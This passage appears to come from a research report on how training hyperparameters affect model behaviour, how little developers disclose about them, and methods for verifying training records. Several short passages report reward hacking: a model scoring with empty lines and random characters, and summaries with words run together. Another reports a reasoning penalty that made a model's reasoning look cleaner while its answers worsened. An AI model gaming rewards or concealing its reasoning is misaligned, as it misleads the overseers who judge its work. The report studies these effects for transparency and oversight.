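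Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, 2026) found an even closer match when they trained models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimizers and compared their losses on many separate batches of held-out text. After the early part of training, the losses of any two models differed by almost the same amount on every batch, about 0.07 for Muon and Adam. This suggests that a better optimizer improves the model evenly, while different training data change what it is good at.

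Results from other kinds of training support the same conclusion. Preference losses performed similarly when carefully tuned. The search over schedules for training on harmful financial advice found no clear difference in alignment at equal loss, and small networks found by random search generalized about as well as trained ones. A developer could reasonably conclude that the data and the reward deserve most of the attention and that the other settings affect only efficiency.

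That conclusion is well supported for average performance on familiar text, but much less so for other behavior. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only two learning rates, two weight decays and two schedules on their own models of about 0.4 billion weights, and they acknowledge that an unusual optimization method could produce models that fall off the curve. *Nexus* may be such a method. Such departures also look small when measured by loss, since the 15-point gap on GSM8K corresponded to a loss difference of only 0.032.

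The constant gap between optimizers was measured on averages over batches, where a rare prompt has little effect. It also held less well on academic papers and computer code, and it did not appear on random tokens. The models' internal representations grew less alike during training, and such hidden differences can matter in later stages. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model forgets less in fine-tuning if developers use the same optimizer as in pre-training.

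The main gap in these studies is that they report loss, pass rates and benchmark scores but seldom test honesty, refusals or behavior in unfamiliar situations. When Kim and colleagues tuned the settings for fine-tuning Llama on everyday instructions, the model became only slightly more useful but gave far fewer harmful responses. If they had measured only usefulness, they would have concluded that those settings affect only efficiency.

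The table sorts the main settings by the evidence so far. "Cost only" applies just to the behavior in the last column.

| Evidence | Setting | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the result | KL coefficient, and the data on which the penalty applies | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmful data |
| Changes the result | Learning rate in fine-tuning on harmless data | Harmful responses at similar usefulness |
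| Changes the result | Number of epochs in fine-tuning, for the same number of updates | Accuracy on maths and science |
| Changes the result | Batch size and response length in reinforcement learning | Fitted ceiling on maths (Khatri and colleagues) |
| Depends on the recipe | Type of loss and numerical precision in reinforcement learning | Fitted ceiling on maths (Khatri and colleagues) |
| Cost only | Scaling of advantages in reinforcement learning | Pass rate on maths (Khatri and colleagues) |
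| Cost only | Standard optimizers in pre-training, each tuned | Loss and benchmark accuracy (Wen and colleagues) |
| Cost only | Learning rate, schedule and weight decay in pre-training | Benchmark loss at equal training loss (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) |
| Missing | Optimizer, batch size and schedule in pre-training | Honesty and refusals in the finished assistant |
| Missing | Learning rate transferred from a smaller model | Any behavior other than loss |
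| Missing | Choice of algorithm at equal reward and divergence | Quality of responses, beyond one small test (Brown and colleagues) |

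## What model cards and papers disclose about optimization

Outsiders can take a training setting into account only if the developer publishes it. Companies describe their models in model cards, system cards and technical reports. The best-known measure of what these documents contain is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from data workers' pay to carbon emissions. One of them, "Model objectives", is whether a company has stated what each stage of training was for.

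### The "Model objectives" indicator

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ask whether the developer clearly describes the learning objective of every stage it names, or the nature of the update to the model. Their scoring note accepts any of three kinds of answer:

- the intent of the stage, such as making the model less harmful
- a mechanistic description, such as minimizing a specific loss function
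- evaluation results from before and after the stage

A developer can disclose all three without giving a number for any setting. Suppose a developer runs the same reinforcement learning stage with β = 1 and then with β = 0.1. In the earlier example, the optimal policy answered correctly 23% of the time with β = 1 and 99.96% of the time with β = 0.1. The statement of intent would be the same for both runs, and so would the formula if β stayed a symbol. The evaluation results would differ, but a reader would not know why.

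A lenient standard makes sense because developers divide training into different stages and give them different names, as acknowledged in the scoring note, and because an index of 100 topics can't examine each one closely. But a company can earn a point on this indicator by describing its training even if no one could use the description to predict or repeat the result.

In 2023 the indicator was one of four in a group called "Methods". The other three covered training stages, software frameworks and other dependencies. The ten companies averaged 48% on this group, compared with 20% on data and 17% on computing power. OpenAI earned two of the four points for GPT-4, although the model's technical report says it contains no further details about the training method.

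### The 2025 scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The drop is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made several others stricter. For example, to earn a point for describing a model's capabilities, companies had to list the ones they had optimized for after pre-training, and a description as broad as "text generation" no longer counted.

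Roughly half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. A stricter scoring note can't explain the decline, because the note for "Model objectives" kept its 2023 wording. A different mix of companies might explain it, since the team scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Companies also cooperated less. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 74% the year before.

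The center publishes each company's answers and scores, along with a sample answer that would earn the point. For the first stage, the sample reads, "During unsupervised pre-training, the objective is next-token prediction." For learning from human feedback, it states only that this stage aligns the model's outputs with human preferences. The sample answer includes no optimizer, coefficient or number of steps.

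Google earned the point for Gemini 2.5 while disclosing even less. Its answer in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is about safety training. For pre-training, it describes filtering and tagging the data and monitoring the model, but not what the model learned to predict. For the later stages, it lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback, which align the model with Google's policies and add other capabilities. The scorers gave the point because the answer described the purpose of each stage.

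Anthropic did not earn the point for Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the explanation that "each stage has numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out". That is probably true of modern training. Even the pre-training of Instella-MoE, a much smaller model, combined three losses. The scorers accepted that general-purpose models have many explicit and implicit objectives, but they wanted a description for each stage. One sentence on each stage's purpose would have been enough, though it would have told readers little about the optimization.

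OpenAI's entry for o3 in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed". In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM describes four stages for Granite 3.3 and names two techniques for the last one, best-of-n sampling and PPO. IBM also says this stage preserves "alignment with the fine-tuned baseline", which suggests a KL penalty, but gives no coefficient. For DeepSeek-R1, the Index team compiled the answers itself, and the passages quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* give the order of the stages and the number of pre-training tokens.

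| Company and model | Stages | Objectives | Training code | Answer on objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a reason for not listing them |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | purpose of the safety work in each stage |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | order of the stages, with some amounts |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | purpose of four stages, with two techniques |

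Published training code could fill in the missing settings, but only one of the 13 companies, IBM, earned the point for it. A company can earn that point with code that differs from what it used internally, so outsiders may still not see the settings of the actual run. Google cited its cloud service, where customers can tune Gemini and choose hyperparameters for their own models. The scorers replied that Google had released no code for training Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

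### Why companies withhold settings

In its entry, Anthropic says it withholds its code, computing power and hardware because the information is proprietary and secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Google makes a similar argument about the amount of computation it used, and adds that attackers could combine several such figures to help reverse-engineer its models.

Training settings have commercial value. IBM estimates that an 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $2 million for hyperparameter searches and $2 million for the final pre-training run. A competitor who could copy the settings might save part of the search cost, but the savings would be limited because the best values depend on the model's size, the batch size and the amount of data. Security is a weaker reason to withhold a KL coefficient than to withhold a model's architecture, since knowing the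 coefficient would not help much in copying or attacking a finished model.

Companies also publish more when someone asks them directly. After seeing their first scores in 2025, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. No one has tested whether a question about coefficients or learning rates would work as well. Wan and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal in 2026 but covers only the 2025 edition.

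### System cards for closed models

System cards for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, mostly report what the finished model can do and how safe it is, and describe training in a few general sentences. OpenAI wrote of o3 and related models that they learn through training "to refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". That describes the outcome of training rather than the objective. In its Index entry, OpenAI also cited a statement that it had increased training computation and reasoning at the time of use by an order of magnitude each. Without a starting figure, readers can't convert that into a number of steps. The later card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted at the start, is no more specific about how reinforcement learning works.

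The cards include more information about checkpoints, but no rule for choosing one. OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints of o3 as well as the release candidates, and outside testers received both early and final versions. The card's 71% score on a software engineering test came from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The score was therefore measured on different weights from the ones customers use.

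The Claude 4 card shows how test results can influence training without appearing in any loss. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave overly detailed answers to requests about children before it understood what the user wanted. The testers worked with the fine-tuning team, and later snapshots improved. The card does not disclose whether the team changed the data, the reward or the number of steps.

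Some companies publish model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google released its model card and report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Google has since been unusually open about a penalty mistakenly applied to a Gemini model's written reasoning during training.

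### Technical reports for open models

Developers who release a model's weights often publish more of its settings, but not always. The Index's five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. These are examples of what different documents give for one stage of training after pre-training:

| Document | Objective | Settings given |
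|---|---|---|
| o3 system card | reinforcement learning, in general terms | none |
| Claude 4 system card | aims and techniques, in general terms | none |
| Gemini 2.5 report | aims and techniques, in general terms | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 paper (R1-Zero) | GRPO formula | β = 0.001; learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶; 512 responses per step; 10,400 steps; reference model replaced every 400 steps |
| Olmo 3 report (7B reasoning model) | length-normalized DPO | β = 5; learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁸; one epoch; 150,000 pairs |
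| Instella-MoE report | DPO | β = 5.0; learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁸; 0.75 of an epoch |

R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek's model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) names the method, GRPO, but most of what a reader needs is in the numbers in DeepSeek's paper. The interval between resets of the reference model matters as much as β, the coefficient on the KL penalty. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400, so if every round had reached its optimum, the effective coefficient would have been about 0.00004 instead of 0.001.

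The first version of the R1 report, from January 2025, gave the formula with β only as a symbol. The value of β appeared in the version that *Nature* published in September, after peer review. Either version would have earned the point in the Index.

Reports rarely explain why a training stage ended when it did. DeepSeek ended R1's first round of reinforcement learning "upon nearing convergence", without defining how near. It then retrained the base model on new data that included responses from that round's checkpoint, so the checkpoint's weights did not carry over into the final model. *HelpSteer3* is more precise, giving the training step of each checkpoint that was kept.

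Information about seeds is also scarce. A report on a large pre-training run usually describes one run, because a second would double the compute. Post-training takes much less. DeepSeek spent about 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and 41,000 on R1's, compared with 2.66 million on pre-training the model both started from. Repeating R1's final training would have taken less than 2% of the compute used for pre-training, so compute is a weaker reason for not measuring variation between runs at that stage.

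### Alignment papers and their appendices

Research papers on alignment usually give more settings than system cards, but often only in an appendix. The main text of the InstructGPT paper gives its reinforcement learning objective with two coefficients, β for the KL penalty and γ for an extra term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Its appendix gives their values as 0.02 and 27.8. It also lists the length of training (256,000 episodes), the batch size (512), and the use of a running average of the weights. A summary of the method as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would leave out the extra term.

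The appendix of the original DPO paper gives a default β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate that rises to 10⁻⁶ over 150 steps. For summarization, the researchers used β = 0.5. Someone who used the default for summarization would have a coefficient one fifth of the one behind the published result.

Even a full list of hyperparameter values can leave the objective unclear when a name such as GRPO covers several formulas. A reader then needs the code to find out which loss the team used.

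### EU documentation duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the training methods and techniques, the key design choices and the reasons for them. It must also cover "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters, "as applicable". These requirements have applied to new models since August 2025.

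The wording goes further than the Index's indicator because it covers reasons and assumptions as well as an objective. But it does not mention a coefficient, a learning rate or a stopping rule. "Parameters" could mean the model's weights, the settings of the training run or both. A provider could treat a KL coefficient as a key design choice and report it, or could argue that describing the method is enough.

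The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Its documentation form has one entry for the design of the training process and another for the reasons behind the main decisions. The form's example for the first entry describes training a model from random weights with the Adam optimizer, first for one epoch with the cross-entropy loss and then for ten epochs on human preferences. This is more specific than the Index's sample answer because it gives the optimizer and the number of epochs, but it omits the learning rate, the batch size, the KL coefficient and the loss for the second stage.

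Most people will never see these answers, because providers only have to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask for it. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate, shorter set of information covering the model's uses, inputs and outputs but not its objective. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

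The public gets a summary of the training data. Meta (2026) filled in the Commission's template for its Muse Spark model and reported more than 10 trillion tokens, collected up to June 2026 from public sources, third parties and Meta's own products. Such a summary helps with questions about copyright and privacy, but it does not cover how training used the data, and the same data could produce different assistants.

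| Disclosure | Who can see it | What it asks for about optimization |
|---|---|---|
| System card | everyone | whatever the company chooses to include |
| Transparency Index answers | everyone | a purpose, a loss or before-and-after results |
| Annex XI documentation | EU and national authorities, on request | methods, design choices and what the model optimizes for |
| Information for companies building on a model | those companies | nothing on the objective |
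| Training-data summary | everyone | nothing |
| Conference checklist | reviewers and, at some conferences, readers | hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them |

The Annex XI documents are confidential, so outsiders can't survey how well companies comply. A company that scored no points for "Model objectives" in the Index may still have given regulators a complete account. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others. Most of the difference came from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies, so it is not evidence that the Code has made companies more open about training.

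Wan and colleagues cite another survey, which examined companies' public promises to the US government. Of 16 companies that had committed to protect their model weights, 11 had by the end of 2024 published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the Index's researchers had asked them. The two groups of companies are not the same, and weight security is a different subject from training settings, but the comparison suggests that companies disclose more when asked a specific question than when they make a general commitment to good practice.

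### Conference checklists

Academic conferences ask the most direct questions about hyperparameters. In its checklist, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks whether a paper specifies all the training details a reader needs to understand its results, such as hyperparameters, how the authors chose them and the type of optimizer. A separate question covers error bars and statistical significance. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics use a checklist with questions about the hyperparameter search, the best values found, and whether a result is an average, a maximum or a single run. AAAI, a general AI conference, asks for the number and range of values authors tried.

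These checklist questions cover several things that system cards leave out, including the search behind the final settings and the choice among runs. They don't guarantee disclosure, because authors fill in the checklists themselves and, at NeurIPS, may answer "no" if they give a reason. Authors also decide which details a reader needs, so a team that regards β or the form of the KL estimator as routine could answer "yes" in good faith and omit it.

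Checklists also apply only to submitted papers, so a company that releases a model with a system card on its website does not have to complete one. A student who trains a billion-weight model for a conference paper may therefore have to answer more detailed public questions about hyperparameters than the developer of a widely used assistant.

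## What a sufficient statement of a training objective would contain

How much a developer should publish about a training stage depends on what readers want to do with the information. Another team may want to reproduce the model. A customer or a safety researcher may want to predict how it behaves. A regulator may want to check a claim about the training, for example that no penalty ever applied to the model's written reasoning.

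Reproducing a result requires the most detail. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using the published GRPO formula. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details. They raised the score to 50% with five changes of their own. Skipping prompts that the model always or never solved added 8 points, and ignoring responses that ran past the length limit added 6. DeepSeek may have handled the same training problems differently, so the missing details are still uncertain.

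Some necessary details hardly look like settings. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 such details from a reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. For example, if the program pads short texts to a standard length with the same token that marks the end of a text, training ignores that token and the model never learns to stop. Reproducing a model therefore requires the code and data as well as the settings.

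Even a complete training recipe can be insufficient to predict the trained model. Huang and colleagues trained their smallest model, with a billion weights, from four random seeds with β = 0.05. Two of the runs ended at divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model and earned more penalized reward than the others. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, because the models had learned to run words together without spaces. The recipe was the same for every seed, so a reader could have foreseen the problem only from results such as the final divergence.

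Checking a developer's claim about its training objective requires evidence that would have been hard to make up afterwards, such as saved checkpoints. The claim must also be specific enough for such evidence to contradict it. "Trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences" describes so many different training runs that hardly any record could show it to be false.

### One stage, described twice

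System cards often describe a whole stage in a sentence like that one. The table describes such a stage in full, using an invented model and numbers. The last column lists what a reader could infer from each row but not from the sentence.

| Line | Invented entry | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Reward-model score, on a scale where the reference model's responses to a typical prompt average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 | How good a reward of 1 is, and so what β means |
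| KL coefficient | β = 0.05 throughout | One standard deviation of reward is worth 20 nats of divergence |
| Estimator and placement | K1, in the reward | The code's gradient matches the written penalty, unlike with K3 in the loss |
| Reference model | The supervised model, with no resets | Which model the penalty protects, and that β keeps its full strength |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ with AdamW, after a 20-step rise | Whether the steps were unusually large for this kind of run |
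| Batch size | 512 responses, one update per batch | Clipping had almost no effect |
| Steps | 2,000 | The whole run used about a million responses |
| Stopping rule | Stop when human raters' preference for the model falls at two checks in a row, with a check every 200 steps | Training ended because people liked the responses less, and not because the reward had leveled off |
| Checkpoint choice | Step 1,600, which the raters liked best | Human ratings acted as a second objective, and the published rating is probably slightly too high |
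| Seeds | Three, with the choice of which to release made before training | The released model is not simply the luckiest of three |
| Result at step 1,600 | Reward 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5 across seeds); divergence 12 nats per response (10 to 15) | How far the model moved, and how much a repeat might differ |

Some inferences require several lines at once. With the reward scale, the final reward and the final divergence, a tester can work out whether the model changed more than the reward required. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, the smallest divergence that can raise the average reward by 1.4 standard deviations is 1.4² / 2, or about 1 nat. This model diverged by 12 nats. Most of the divergence therefore came from changes the reward did not require, perhaps in tone or length, and the tester would know to look for them.

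The reward scale can also decide whether a run works. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights that learned to earn high rewards with empty lines and random characters, while its divergence rose sharply. Training became much more stable once the researchers normalized the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the best human ratings with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings at 0 and 2. A reader who knows only that training used a penalty can't tell which of these cases applies.

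The entry gives no reasons for any choice. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documents that would include them. Developers would record what a system optimizes for, why they chose that, and what evidence would change their minds, and would update the record after release. The reports would cover the system's effects on its users as well as its training, so they would complement a list of settings rather than replace it.

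### Recipes and results

A developer could reasonably publish only the last line of the table and leave out the recipe. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting across training methods. They also used supervised learning to train a small network on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, and both showed the same trade-off between the new task and the old one. In that experiment, the trade-off depended on the policy that training reached, regardless of the algorithm used. A customer worried about lost abilities might therefore learn more from the divergence than from ten training settings.

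Developers sometimes choose settings by their results. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI team picked the KL coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of divergence they considered reasonable. The team also often trained several reward models from different seeds and kept the best. A line on seeds in the statement of the objective would reveal this selection.

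However, results cover only what the developer measured. Google's misplaced penalty, for example, made a model's reasoning look cleaner while its solutions got worse. A reader who knew which text the penalty applied to would have had reason to distrust the cleaner reasoning. Recipes are most useful as warnings about behavior that nobody has tested or that training has taught the model to hide.

With access to intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can run their own tests instead of relying on the measurements the developer chose. The finding that longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune came partly from public OLMo checkpoints. The developer of a closed model could give selected testers access to these checkpoints without releasing the weights.

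If a developer will publish only a few lines, the most useful details are probably what the reward and penalties measured, the final reward and divergence with their spread across seeds, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint. The learning rate and batch size are less useful to most readers.

### The case against publishing more

Companies object that settings are trade secrets, and some are. *DAPO* shows how much the details can matter, since its team beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps and then published everything. But disclosing the final divergence or the number of seeds would help a competitor much less than disclosing the full recipe. Openness also need not ruin a business. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and disclosed six items that no other company did, though it sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness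 more than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. If all of them had to disclose the same things, the most open company would at least not give its rivals a one-sided advantage.

The concern about misuse is weaker for most of these lines, because anyone who has a model's weights or can fine-tune it can weaken its refusals without knowing the original settings. It is more reasonable when the recipe itself is dangerous, as with a reward for successful cyberattacks, but a developer could withhold those details and still report the rest.

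Without the data and code, settings are of little use for reproducing a training run, but some are still useful for predicting its result. A learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model and the batch size, whereas a divergence of 85 nats on short summaries is a warning sign regardless of the code.

Finally, a long list can hide the important facts. A reader of Huang and colleagues' 20-odd details would struggle to guess which matter most. But a useful entry can be short. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) gives each run's algorithm, number of steps, responses per prompt, learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient in one row of a table. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) states in one sentence that its main evaluations used the checkpoint from step 200. Developers could put the results and the most influential settings first and leave the rest to a configuration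 file.

### Telling only the regulator

Confidential disclosure answers much of the objection about trade secrets, and EU law already provides for it, though without naming particular settings. But outside researchers can neither use the information nor check what the regulator concluded from it. Companies may resist even confidential disclosure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, says developers are likely to be unwilling to show a verifier their data, weights and hyperparameters.

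As a compromise, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short code computed from the file. In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing the code, so the developer can keep the record private but can't rewrite it unnoticed in a later dispute. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that include the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and seeds, and ties them to the exact file of released weights. The signature establishes who made the record's claims and which model they concern, but not whether they are true.

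### Checking a training record

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and sees whether the result is close enough to the developer's. Repeating many stretches would take a lot of compute, so the paper adds a test that needs less. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data it was reportedly just trained on. The paper's new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

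Choi and colleagues tested their method on language models with up to a billion weights. They acknowledge that it can miss small amounts of secret data, and that a developer might disguise a change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than reported. They also acknowledge that it does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance, so it can't check the invented entry above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the "training" code could overwrite the weights with values computed beforehand. Rerunning it would give a perfect match, so someone also has to inspect the code.

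*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of steps during training. It slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. Replays alone would miss a single false step 99% of the time, but the chance of missing all of 500 false steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The method is therefore well suited to catching a setting that differs from the declared one for much of a run. It keeps the training program private, so a regulator would still have to inspect the program to confirm that β was 0.05. It also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

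Cryptography can remove the need for that kind of trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving the 47 days of Olmo 3's base training would take about 129 years on the same hardware.

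Proving a result of training takes far less computation than proving how the training was done. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before an auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then proves what loss the model reaches on those texts without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted. An auditor could use this method to check a claim about how the finished model responds to harmful requests, but not a claim that training never penalized the model's written reasoning.

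Other proposals change who runs or records the training. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a neutral platform trains the model and signs the record, though so far it handles only simple tasks on tables and images. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer who hires someone else to train a model specifies the whole task in advance and pays only if every randomly chosen stretch of training passes a replay.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor alongside AI chips to record what they compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such records need more research before they could withstand determined cheating. The records might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but verifying which goals a model was trained to follow is still an open problem, especially without exposing private information.
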